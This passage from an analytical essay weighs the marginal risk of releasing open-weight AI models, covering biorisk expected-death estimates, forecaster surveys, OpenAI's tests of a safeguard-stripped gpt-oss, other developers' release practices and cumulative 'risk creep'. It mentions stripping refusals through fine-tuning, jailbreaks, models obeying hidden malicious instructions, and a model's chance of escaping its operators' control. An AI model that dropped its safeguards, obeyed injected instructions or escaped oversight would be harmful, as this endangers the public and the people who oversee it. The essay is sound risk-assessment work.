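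With AI, the mean is therefore about 58,000 deaths a year, compared with a median of 14,000. The baseline range, from 146 to 35,000, implies a mean about 4.0 times the median, or about 8,000 deaths a year. AI then adds roughly 50,000 expected deaths a year, whereas the difference between the medians is 12,000. Righetti values those 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion, using $8.75 million per death. At the same value per death, 50,000 deaths come to more than $400 billion.

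About half of the expected loss of 58,000 comes from the worst 5% of cases. These lie above the published 90% range, so a reader who looks only at the median and that range could miss this half of the loss.

A second calculation gives a similar answer. The range for the yearly probability of an epidemic in the AI scenario, 0.15% to 12.75%, implies a mean of about 2.6%. Multiplying this by 2.5 million deaths gives 65,000 expected deaths a year. A table in Righetti's appendix shows a similar gap between mean and median for one input, the number of attempted attacks a year in the United States, with a mean of 0.46 and a median of 0.1.

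The correction depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution and can be badly wrong. Six subject-matter experts reviewed Righetti's model, and their pooled estimates of deaths had a median of 5,000 at baseline (range 58 to 237,000) and 7,000 in the AI scenario (range 500 to 550,000). The same formula gives means of about 120,000 at baseline and 67,000 with AI, which would imply that AI reduces expected deaths. This happens because the very low figure of 58 widens the baseline distribution, and the formula assumes that the upper tail is as long as the lower one. Anyone with the simulated results can avoid the conversion by averaging them directly.

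Righetti told his reviewers that most of the expected damage might come from extreme outcomes. He gave them an invented epidemic with a 50% chance of killing 10,000 people, a 40% chance of killing 100,000 and a 10% chance of killing 10 million. He put the average at 1.4 million deaths, but the correct figure is 1.045 million. The correction strengthens his point, because the worst outcome then accounts for 96% of the total. He also showed that a carelessly chosen probability curve can overstate the risk by giving too much weight to disasters larger than anyone believes possible.

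The assumed severity of an epidemic matters as much as the choice of statistic. In the studies of past epidemics that Righetti consulted, most estimates of the average toll were between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths, but they fell to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million once he excluded epidemics that killed more than 100 million people. His own 90% range is 100,000 to 10 million deaths, and its upper end is below the toll of COVID-19. If that range describes a lognormal distribution, about one such epidemic in 2,000 would kill more than 100 million people. This share may be too low, because the death tolls of past epidemics were heavy-tailed. But biosecurity experts in one of his surveys thought that a deliberate attack was much less likely to cause such a large epidemic than the historical record suggests.

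Severity also changes more than probability in his most alarming scenario, in which AI helps discover more dangerous viruses as well. The yearly probability of an epidemic rises only slightly, from about 1.05% to 1.3%, but median deaths rise from 14,000 to about 50,000. An assessment that reported only the probability would miss this increase in deaths.

### What the forecasters thought

Six experts and five "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records, reviewed Righetti's estimates in early 2025. Their median estimate for the yearly probability of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6% in the AI scenario, slightly below his own figures. The reviewers had read a draft containing his estimates, which makes the agreement less reassuring. Individual answers also varied widely, and some people's 90% ranges for the same quantity did not overlap.

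A larger survey avoided this problem by not showing participants his estimates. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters. The median expert put the yearly probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% when experts assumed that AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. The two efforts are not independent, because Righetti helped to run the survey, used its results in his model, and was later a senior author of the trial with novices.

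Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. The researchers then found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025, according to a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey.

The experts' 1.5% figure may overstate what they now think the risk is. Someone who imagines a capability arriving years early will probably also imagine faster progress in AI generally, and some of the increase may reflect that. The institute's next survey, which began after o3's result, suggests that people did not revise their views so sharply. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, again reports a median of 0.3%, from 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. This survey also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage, so if anything its figure should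 have been higher.

The forecasts varied widely around the median. A quarter of the 77 forecasters put the probability at 0.005% or less, and a quarter put it at 1% or more, at least two hundred times as high. The expected loss from a human-caused epidemic might not justify much precaution at the low end, but it would dominate almost any assessment at the high end.

This group also predicted the outcome of the trial with novices. The median forecast was that 12% of people would finish the core sequence without AI and 27% with it. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. The virologists expected 30% and 40%, and the superforecasters came closest with 8% and 16%. The subgroups were small, and none of the differences between them was statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence that superforecasters are more accurate than specialists.

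Forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on a written test and overestimated how much it would help novices in a laboratory. An estimate of catastrophic risk based on test scores alone is therefore less well supported than one that starts from a trial with people doing laboratory work.

When Parry and colleagues told the forecasters the results, 26 of the 65 who replied lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This modest response seems reasonable, because the trial tested only one barrier, for one kind of person, with models that would soon be out of date.

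The forecasters also considered a future trial in which 25% of people with AI finished the core sequence, compared with 5% of people without it. Their median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.7% in that case, up from 0.3% in the original survey, so a fivefold uplift in laboratory skill roughly doubled the estimated risk. In Righetti's scenario, an elevenfold rise in graduates' success makes an epidemic seven times as likely. The two estimates are hard to compare directly because Righetti counts smaller epidemics and only deliberate attacks. But both imply that risk grows more slowly than skill, since an attacker also needs a motive and has to succeed at every other step of an attack.

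The forecasters' median prediction was that 7% of people with AI would finish the sequence in 2026, rising to 11% by 2030. If they are right, the fivefold uplift is still far off. But they badly misjudged both the written test and the first trial, so repeating the trial with current models would be more useful than another round of forecasts.

### The missing forecast for open weights

The survey by Williams and colleagues comes closest to addressing whether to publish weights. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to recreate a virus. With protective measures in place, the median estimate fell to 0.4%, close to the 0.3% baseline.

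One of those measures was a legal requirement that companies making synthetic genetic material screen their customers and orders. The other, as described in the body of the institute's summary, combined a requirement that frontier models have closed weights with safeguards against jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into answering forbidden requests. The summary's list of key findings includes the screening and the safeguards but not the closed weights.

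Combining them makes sense because users of an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. But it also makes it impossible to tell how much of the fall from 1.25% to 0.4% is due to closed weights. Screening might account for most of it, since an attacker would need the materials whichever model gave the advice. In that case, publishing the weights would add little risk once governments made screening compulsory. If the experts doubted that screening would work, closed weights and safeguards might account for most of the fall.

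The marginal risk of open weights is the difference between two forecasts that hold everything else fixed, including the screening:

$$\text{marginal risk} = P(\text{epidemic} \mid \text{open weights, screening}) - P(\text{epidemic} \mid \text{closed weights, screening})$$

The 0.4% is an estimate of the second term and includes safeguards against jailbreaking. The first term is presumably between 0.4% and 1.25%, so the marginal risk is between zero and 0.85 percentage points a year. At the survey's minimum of 100,000 deaths per epidemic, the upper end is at least 850 expected deaths a year. That range would be the effect of a rule covering every frontier model. For a single release, an assessor would also have to consider what people could already do with the open-weight models they had downloaded.

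## What do developers measure before they release weights?

A careful developer measures what its model could do after an attacker has altered it, then compares that with what models people can already use are able to do. OpenAI did this before it published gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight language models, in August 2025. Its researchers found that the release added little dangerous capability. They did not estimate how much it changed the chance of a catastrophe, or how many people a catastrophe would kill.

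### Testing the altered model

Developers of earlier open-weight models mostly reported how often their models refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, object that these figures describe the released version, which a determined attacker will modify. The figures may also become less informative as models grow. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous capability more in larger models.

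OpenAI's researchers altered the larger gpt-oss model themselves. They made one version that no longer refused requests and two others that were as capable as they could make them, one in biology and one in hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not train such a model from scratch. They did not test for AI self-improvement, a third danger that OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was not close to high capability in that area.

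In biology, OpenAI compared an altered version of gpt-oss with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with its own closed model o3. It used a version of o3 that does not refuse, to approximate what people could get from the ordinary version by tricking it. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. A score below o3's was therefore evidence about the absolute danger of gpt-oss as well as the danger it added.

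| Test | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Altered gpt-oss compared with open-weight rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | one point higher | about the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | lower | slightly higher than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | lower | no clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | lower | significantly higher |
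| Four tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | similar on average | 3–5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 |
| Professional hacking challenges | lower | no comparison |
| Simulated networks, without hints | both scored zero | no comparison |

In biology, the altered model was generally the most capable of the open-weight models, though mostly by small margins. It beat the human expert baseline on the long answers but fell short of experts at finding errors in protocols. Zhang (2026) observes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that the best models, open and closed, came within five percentage points of expert performance on unwritten laboratory knowledge. A model can therefore be only slightly more capable than its rivals when all of them are already rather good.

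The hacking results were more reassuring. Extra training produced no clear improvement, and the model usually failed for ordinary reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker searching through downloaded code might be able to fail that many times, but on a live system the failures would probably attract attention.

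The researchers compared the hacking results only with o3's, so they did not measure how much hacking capability gpt-oss added beyond other open-weight models. o3 was still a sensible baseline, because anyone could pay to use it and it refused only 0.7% of the test requests.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was small, and their results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. OpenAI released the models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets users modify and redistribute them (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025).

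### Errors in both directions

OpenAI altered its own model but not the rival models it was compared with. In an invented example, gpt-oss scores 40 on a test as released and 50 after alteration, while a rival scores 46 as released and would score 54 if altered. The researchers would record gpt-oss as four points ahead, although it would be four points behind if both models were altered. This error exaggerates what a release adds, so it makes a finding that the release adds little more credible. When Wallace and colleagues compared the models as released and without web browsing, on most of the biology tests some other open-weight model matched or nearly matched gpt-oss.

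But testing rival models without altering them also understates the existing danger. If altered rivals are more capable than their scores suggest, gpt-oss adds less risk, but the total risk is higher than anyone has measured. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that they were underestimating the rivals' worst-case capabilities. They also warned that developers should consider absolute risk, because a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each one adds only a little risk.

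OpenAI may also have underestimated its own model. The researchers trained the model on fairly small sets of examples and gave it basic tools, and an attacker can return to the same weights years later with better tools. This is probably a minor problem for the comparison with rivals, which would benefit from the same tools. It is a bigger problem for the claim that gpt-oss is below the High level, since that claim depends on how capable the model can become, regardless of how it ranks against rivals.

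Some of the uncertainty is statistical noise. A few tests have margins of error several points wide, so a finding of "no clear difference" could mean a small advantage or none.

### A worst case without a catastrophe

"Worst case", in the title of the OpenAI study, means the highest capability an attacker might obtain, not the deadliest outcome. OpenAI's researchers chose to test biology and hacking because misuse there could do severe harm, and they did not wait for a disaster to happen first. This partly answers the complaint that marginal-risk assessments only cover harms with a long record. But severity does not affect the test scores, which are the same whether the attack a model might assist would kill ten people or a million.

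The three-to-five-point lead over DeepSeek R1 may not change the probability of an epidemic if attackers can easily learn the same skills elsewhere, but it could change it a good deal if one of those skills is the last obstacle for people who have everything else they need. For an epidemic that kills a million people, a rise of one in 100,000 in the yearly probability means ten more expected deaths a year, and a rise of one in 1,000 means a thousand more. An assessor can't choose between these figures from the scores alone, and would need the other quantities in a calculation like Righetti's, such as the number of people who would attempt an attack.

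Wallace and colleagues wrote that they were not making a final determination of the risk, which OpenAI reaches by also considering threat models and safeguards. They listed factors that could affect marginal risk but that their scores did not capture, including how easy a model is to run and how often it makes things up.

Developers can still settle some cases with a capability test, without estimating a probability. If even the altered model cannot perform a step that an attack requires, and people can't perform it either, the release hardly changes the chance of that attack. The zero scores on simulated networks were good evidence of this kind in 2025. This reasoning weakens as models approach expert level, because they no longer fail outright and someone has to judge how much partial success matters.

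Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". His claim seems too strong for a model that fails every relevant task, but about right for one that nearly matches the experts.

### Who gets the altered model?

Zhang argues that developers often don't define the attacker, which makes their test results hard to interpret or compare. He wants developers to specify six things before testing, including the attacker's prior knowledge, money and time, much as medical researchers register a plan before a trial.

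OpenAI did better than this criticism suggests, because it stated its attacker's skills and budget. But describing one attacker doesn't establish how many there are, and after a release that number is hard to separate from the attacker's skills and budget. Only one group needs the million-dollar budget, because a professional team can strip the safeguards from a model and publish the result for ordinary users to download, as Tse and colleagues point out.

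People began altering gpt-oss soon after its release, and *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) reports that hundreds of versions without its safeguards have appeared. These mostly show that people remove refusals, which is cheap, rather than that anyone has paid to make the model better at biology. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* puts monthly downloads of the larger gpt-oss model at over three million. Almost all of the people downloading it are presumably harmless, but an estimate of the probability of catastrophe would have to start from a number like this.

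A model's size can also limit its misuse. The largest open-weight models need so much computing power to run and retrain that Tse and colleagues expect mainly well-resourced attackers to exploit them. An assessor who looked only at the score would therefore overestimate the danger from a huge model compared with a slightly weaker one that runs on a laptop.

### Inkling, tested against models already available

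Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, with open weights in July 2026. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company did not present Inkling as the strongest model available and had trained it partly on data generated by existing open models.

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company decided to release the weights of its model Inkling. The main consideration was whether Inkling would add "material incremental risk" beyond that of existing open-weight models, so this was a marginal assessment with a post-AI baseline. Four outside organisations tested the model before release. One of them, FAR.AI, looked for dangerous capabilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Another, Apollo Research, looked for scheming and sabotage by the model itself, which the 2024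 framework leaves out.

The company also trained versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests, and found that they remained comparable to existing open-weight models. It calls this an attempt to elicit worst-case capabilities, the same term OpenAI used for its own test. But as the post describes it, this test was weaker than OpenAI's, because the training removed refusals without trying to make the model better at biology or hacking.

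Thinking Machines went further than OpenAI in another respect. It accepted that a model can add risk without being more capable than its rivals, and considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful capabilities easier to use. A much more convenient model could lead more people to attempt harm even if it were no more capable, and a capability score would not measure that effect.

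However, the post gives conclusions without scores. Thinking Machines describes the results as "in line with" other open-weight models but doesn't define how much added risk would be material, so it is unclear whether a rise of one in 100,000 in the yearly chance of a pandemic would qualify. The company also observes that defenders already face models at least as strong as Inkling. That is a fair reason to think this release changed little, but it is not an estimate of how dangerous those models are. Thinking Machines says it has not yet worked out how uncertainty should affect a decision to widen access.

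Both companies have looked for safeguards that users cannot simply train away. One idea is to leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. OpenAI roughly halved several biology-related datasets for gpt-oss, but the model's biology scores were about what its general ability would predict, so the filtering made no visible difference. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites experiments by other researchers in which filtering significantly reduced what models knew about dangerous biology, and suggests that the result may depend on how developers filter. A developer that relies on filtering should therefore test whether its own filtering worked.

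### Meta's condition that a model "uniquely enable" a threat

Meta took a different approach in the Frontier AI Framework it published in 2025. It started from catastrophic outcomes, described threat scenarios that could lead to them, and reserved its most serious category for a model that would uniquely enable someone to carry out such a scenario. On a strict reading, a model meets this condition only if nobody could carry out the scenario without it:

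$$p^{\text{without}} = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad p^{\text{with}} > 0$$

Suppose a few expert groups could already start an epidemic that would kill a million people, and releasing a model raises the yearly probability from 0.1% to 0.2%. The release adds 1,000 expected deaths a year, but it does not meet the condition of uniquely enabling the epidemic, because the epidemic was already possible. Releasing a second model makes a new attack of the same size possible, with a yearly probability of one in a billion. This release meets the condition, although it adds only 0.001 expected deaths a year. Applied this way, the condition depends on whether a release makes an attack newly possible, regardless of how likely the attack is.

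Meta's framework also had a lower category that closed part of this gap. Meta said it would not release a model that gave significant uplift towards a catastrophic scenario, even if the model did not uniquely enable it, unless the company could first reduce the risk. Testers would probably notice if the doubling in the example came from a few people getting a lot of help, but if it came from slight help to a very large number of people, the model could pass because each person's uplift could look insignificant.

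In April 2026 Meta introduced a successor, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. Meta describes it as significantly updated and more rigorous (*Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, 2026) and says it defines threat models, evaluation protocols and deployment thresholds. The company first applied it to Muse Spark, a closed model. The *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* covers chemical and biological threats, cybersecurity and loss of control, and compares the model with Meta's thresholds and with models of similar capability.

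Meta tested Muse Spark both before and after adding safeguards. The results with safeguards are the better guide to what users of a closed model will encounter, but the results without them are more relevant to an open-weight model, because users can remove the safeguards. Even those results leave out whatever an attacker could add by further training. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that Meta promised in August 2026 to publish the weights of a later model, Muse Spark 1.2, for which the results without safeguards will therefore be more relevant.

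Meta released the weights of a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, on the day of that promise. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) gave it 35 points on an index of general capability, compared with 57 for Muse Spark 1.2 and 38 for Qwen3.6 27B, a model of about the same size as Glimmer. By that measure, Glimmer probably added little to what people could already download, though a general index is a poor substitute for a test of dangerous skills.

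According to NVIDIA's developer page *Muse Glimmer*, Meta's published results for Glimmer include safety, chemistry and biology benchmarks. These scores are useful for comparing released models. They do not show the most a model could do after someone alters it, which OpenAI tried to find for gpt-oss, unless the developer also tests an altered version.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published a letter alongside the release. According to Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models*, the letter gives Meta's independent board authority over the safety criteria for releasing models. This could make it harder for managers to relax the criteria when a competitor gets ahead. But a board that receives only capability scores would have to guess the chance of a catastrophe itself.

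### Releasing a model in stages

Z.AI, the Chinese company also known as Zhipu, helped write the framework by Tse and colleagues and offers its GLM-5.3 as an example. Citing the risk of misuse, the company first let selected security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings. It then opened access more widely, including through an API, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. A developer that works in this order can learn from real users while it can still withdraw the model.

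The benefit of a staged release depends on whether a bad result would have stopped the last stage. A delay alone is not evidence of caution. @IT's Japanese article *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports that the analyst firm RedMonk found a growing wait between announcing a model and publishing its weights, which is increasingly explained by commercial decisions rather than safety reviews, as it once was.

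Outside researchers have since found that GLM-5.3 is good at hacking. In October 2026, a report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* described how the model turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. Other available models might have managed the same thing, so the report does not establish a large marginal risk. But it shows how quickly the 2025 results went out of date, since gpt-oss and o3 had both scored zero on OpenAI's simulated networks fourteen months earlier.

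Closed models have advanced as well, so comparisons with them can keep showing little added risk even as both open and closed models become more dangerous. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones on average. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive testing for open-weight models that exceed the closed frontier, and lighter measures for those well below it. This is a practical way to use limited effort, but a model well below the 2026 frontier may be far more capable than any model OpenAI compared in 2025.

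Tse and colleagues sort releases into green, yellow and red zones. Developers can release a green model with standard precautions, should restrict or stage the release of a yellow one, and should suspend the release of a red one. The decision rests on an overall judgement, not on capability alone. Tse and colleagues also say developers should report wider uncertainty for open-weight models than for closed ones, because nobody knows how well the safeguards will survive. That advice is sound, and developers could follow it by reporting a range of probabilities.

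### How common is this kind of testing?

Few developers test open-weight models with methods designed for open weights. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposes a set of "proportional evaluation" approaches, because most existing practices were designed for closed models and do not account for the risks peculiar to open weights. It also reviews 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family satisfied all four of the approaches labelled PE1 to PE4, and most satisfied none.

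The result describes how developers test, not whether the 36 releases were dangerous. Some of the models may have been too weak to justify elaborate tests. But a developer that never tests an altered version of its model has little basis for saying that the altered version adds no risk. Paskov and colleagues give a reason to treat the gpt-oss study as an example of what developers can do, not what they usually do.

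Özcan and colleagues make a similar complaint about the weeks after the gpt-oss release, when DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. The companies may have judged their models safe, but outsiders had to trust that judgement. Özcan and colleagues also criticise OpenAI for deciding by its own rules and without external oversight. SecureBio helped to run some of OpenAI's tests and the evaluation group METR gave feedback, but OpenAI made the final decision itself.

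Independent testing is growing, though much of it concerns everyday faults. In December 2026, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reported on 17 benchmarks run by the company Gray Swan, which measure faults such as cheating on tasks and obeying malicious instructions hidden in a document. Open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones, and attackers succeeded against one of NVIDIA's open models 94.3% of the time, which matters to a business choosing a model to run on its own computers. The tests also showed that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, but an attacker with an open-weight model can simply remove those safeguards.

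## Can many small increases in risk go unrecorded over time?

The total risk from open-weight models could rise unnoticed to several times its original level through releases that each add only a little. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, calls this "risk creep" in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). It is especially troublesome for rare catastrophes, because their probability can multiply for years without one occurring.

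### Ten releases that each look small

An assessor's choice of baseline determines whether she can see small increases in risk add up. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, reviewed developers' safety policies and found that the companies did not consistently specify whether their baseline was pre-AI or post-AI. A pre-AI baseline stays fixed, for example at the technology of 2023, while a post-AI baseline moves whenever somebody releases a more dangerous model.

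Suppose the yearly probability of an epidemic that kills a million people is 0.1% before any open-weight model exists. Ten developers then publish models one after another, and each release raises the probability by a fifth of what it was before. The result is

$$0.1\% \times 1.2^{10} \approx 0.62\%$$

| | Yearly risk | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the pre-AI baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
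| Before any release | 0.10% | | |
| After release 1 | 0.12% | 0.02 points | 0.02 points |
| After release 5 | 0.25% | 0.04 points | 0.15 points |
| After release 10 | 0.62% | 0.10 points | 0.52 points |

An assessor with a post-AI baseline sees the risk rise by 20% with each release, so she approves all ten if she objects only to rises above 25%. With a pre-AI baseline, she would report after the tenth release that the risk was more than six times its original level, an increase of about 5,200 expected deaths a year. The tenth release alone adds about as much risk as existed at the start.

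She could state her limit in percentage points instead. A rule against adding more than 0.05 points would stop the seventh release, but its developer could publish an intermediate model first and split the increase into two smaller steps, each within the limit. And if six companies each publish two models a year, and each model adds 0.04 points, the yearly risk grows by 0.48 points every year without anyone breaking the rule. To prevent this, somebody has to limit the total risk from all developers, or how fast it grows.

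*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk. It objects in particular to developers justifying an open-weight release by comparing it with their own previous one. The growth is exponential if the rule allows a fixed percentage increase each time, as in the example. If the limit were set in percentage points, risk would grow more steadily but still have no ceiling.

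The post-AI figures are not wrong. If every assessor measures her own step accurately, the steps add up exactly to the total increase:

$$R_{10} - R_0 = (R_1 - R_0) + (R_2 - R_1) + \dots + (R_{10} - R_9)$$

Small increases in risk would not go unrecorded if someone kept a running total, but nobody is responsible for keeping one. Most assessments also don't give a number to add, so ten reports that each conclude the risk is "low" can't be combined into a total.

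The record of disasters would not reveal the increase either, because the chance of a decade without the epidemic would fall only from about 99% to about 94%.

The example assumes that nothing lowers the risk in the meantime. Governments might tighten controls on synthetic DNA, or vaccine development might get faster, and total risk could then stay level while models improve. An assessor who looks only at the latest increase would miss that too. OpenAI's researchers found that gpt-oss added little risk, but they warned that developers should also watch absolute risk.

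Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. The second is much harder to do with open weights, because a developer cannot reduce the risk by withdrawing old models. Most of the reduction would have to come from measures outside the models, such as better screening of DNA orders.

### The case for comparing with what already exists

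There is still a good argument for the post-AI baseline. If anyone can already download a model that gives an attacker all the help he can use, withholding an equivalent model prevents little harm and denies researchers and businesses its benefits. A developer deciding on one release controls only that release, and measuring its risk against a 2023 baseline would include risks that would remain if the developer cancelled it.

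The Frontier Model Forum adds that a fixed historical baseline could put careful developers at a disadvantage when others proceed with weaker safeguards. It also points out that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. If laboratory equipment becomes cheaper, for instance, an assessor using a 2023 baseline could wrongly attribute the resulting increase in risk to AI.

This argument depends on the new model being a duplicate in its effects, which similar test scores do not guarantee. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) consider a company that relaxes its model's safeguards because a competitor offers an equally capable model with weaker ones. They say the total risk of misuse stays the same only if attackers know about the competitor's riskier model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two models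 together.

Williams and colleagues question the first two conditions. An attacker may use a famous model without realising that a lesser-known one would help him more, and moving from a chatbot on a website to a model he has to run himself can take effort and expensive hardware. They think the third is unlikely to hold, because models have different strengths and an attacker can combine them.

The conditions on awareness and switching are probably easier to meet when both models in the comparison are open-weight, because someone who can download and run one can usually find the other on the same website. The condition on combining models is no easier to meet, and an assessor who tests each model alone will not learn whether it holds.

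Some risks also grow with use, whatever else is available. If one chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, a second that does so just as often exposes more people to it. Williams and colleagues similarly argue that if one model has a 1% chance of escaping its operators' control, two such models could double the chance of an escape. The 2024 framework covers only intentional misuse, so an assessor who follows it would leave out both effects.

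A company also has to establish that its competitor's model is as capable as its own and has weaker safeguards. If the company overestimates that model's capability or underestimates its safeguards, it will relax its own protections too far. Open-weight models are at least easier to use as a baseline than closed ones, because anyone can download and test them.

### When every developer counts itself last

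Some critics reject the comparison with other developers. They argue that people may not endanger others just because someone else already does, and that the comparison discourages developers from cooperating to keep the total risk down. They also doubt that one developer's share of the risk can be negligible when only a few companies build the most capable systems. With three developers, they reason, each should account for roughly a third of the risk.

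The best reply to the claim about shares shows that a developer's marginal contribution can be far below a third. Suppose each of three companies has an 80% chance of building a system powerful enough to kill everyone. Whoever builds one first has a 90% chance of failing to make it safe, and if the first system is safe, it prevents any later disaster. With three companies and with two, the probabilities of catastrophe are

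$$0.9 \times (1 - 0.2^3) = 89.28\%, \qquad 0.9 \times (1 - 0.2^2) = 86.4\%$$

Each company can truthfully say that its own participation adds only 2.88 percentage points to the chance that everyone dies. If a regulator allowed any project that added less than five points, all three would pass, and the total chance would be almost 90%.

The reply is correct about the arithmetic, but it makes the marginal test look worse. The three contributions of 2.88 points total 8.64, so more than 80 points of risk are attributed to no company. If the companies had entered one at a time, the assessor would have found that the first added 72 points, the second 14.4 and the third 2.88, for the full 89.28. The other points go uncounted only because each company takes its two competitors as given and counts itself last.

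The critics' estimate of a third is nearly right when the risks are small and independent. If each of three companies had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be 2.97%, and each company would add about 0.98 points. Most yearly estimates for pandemics are this small or smaller, so the large probabilities in the example are not the main concern with open-weight models. But duplication can have the same effect even when the risks are small. Suppose three developers are about to publish equivalent models, and any one of them would raise the yearly risk of a million-death epidemic from 0.1% to 0.3%. Cancelling one release would not reduce the risk, because attackers could use either of the other models. Each release therefore has a marginal risk of zero, although together they add 2,000 expected deaths a year.

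Courts have faced a similar problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause his cancer. Each mining company can argue that he would have fallen ill even without the exposure at its mine. Courts in some jurisdictions hold all the companies liable anyway.

The appropriate comparison therefore depends on who is deciding. For a developer that cannot influence its competitors, a post-AI comparison shows what its own choice would change. A government that can bind all three developers should compare a world with the three models to a world with none of them. But if one developer is in a country that will not cooperate, the government cannot bind all three, and this comparison will overstate what a restriction could achieve.

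### What the companies' policies allow

Williams and colleagues found in October 2025 that the safety policies of at least six companies referred, explicitly or implicitly, to competitors' models. Most of these provisions concern safeguards and security in general, not the decision to publish weights. Several of the companies have since changed their policies. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the policies' published versions and traced individual commitments from one version to the next.

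| Company | Comparison with other models in 2025 | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | could lower safeguards if a competitor crossed a danger threshold without equivalent ones | rewrote the policy in February 2026 |
| OpenAI | may lower safeguards in a similar case, but must stay more protective than the competitor | no later version in Zhu's collection |
| Google DeepMind | may lower security if similar public models have weaker security | version 3.1 strengthened more existing commitments than it weakened |
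| Meta | applies its most serious category only if a threat scenario would not occur without the model | may now deploy "high" risk models with sufficient safeguards |
| Microsoft | considers uplift beyond available tools, including open-weight models | reviews the policy at least every twelve months instead of every six |
| Amazon | considers uplift beyond public research and existing tools | no later version in Zhu's collection |

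Anthropic's change is the most relevant to risk creep. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's first policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next danger level. By 2025 the policy also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones, on the grounds that the added risk would be small.

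Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer commits the company to keep the absolute risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what other developers do. Anthropic says the overall risk depends on many developers. It argues that if a careful developer stopped alone, it would lose its ability to do safety research, and the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

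The version of Anthropic's policy in force since July 2026 makes gradual increases in risk easier to see. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months that analyzes the absolute risk remaining for each threat. It promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if they add little to the risk from other developers. If it considers the industry-wide risk high and goes ahead partly because its own models would add little to it, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors' and how that comparison affected its assessment. When this argument plays a major role, the company's board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must both approve the report.

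The policy uses both kinds of baseline. For novel chemical and biological weapons, the threshold depends on whether a model could replace scarce experts whom a team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic suggests comparing against a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so a model can cross this threshold even if competitors' models crossed it earlier. Anthropic will then have recorded the danger, but it has not promised to stop because of it.

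OpenAI sets more conditions on lowering its safeguards. Under *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company would first confirm that a competitor had released a high-risk system without comparable protections. It would also announce the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. When it published a separate document on its legal obligations in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach.

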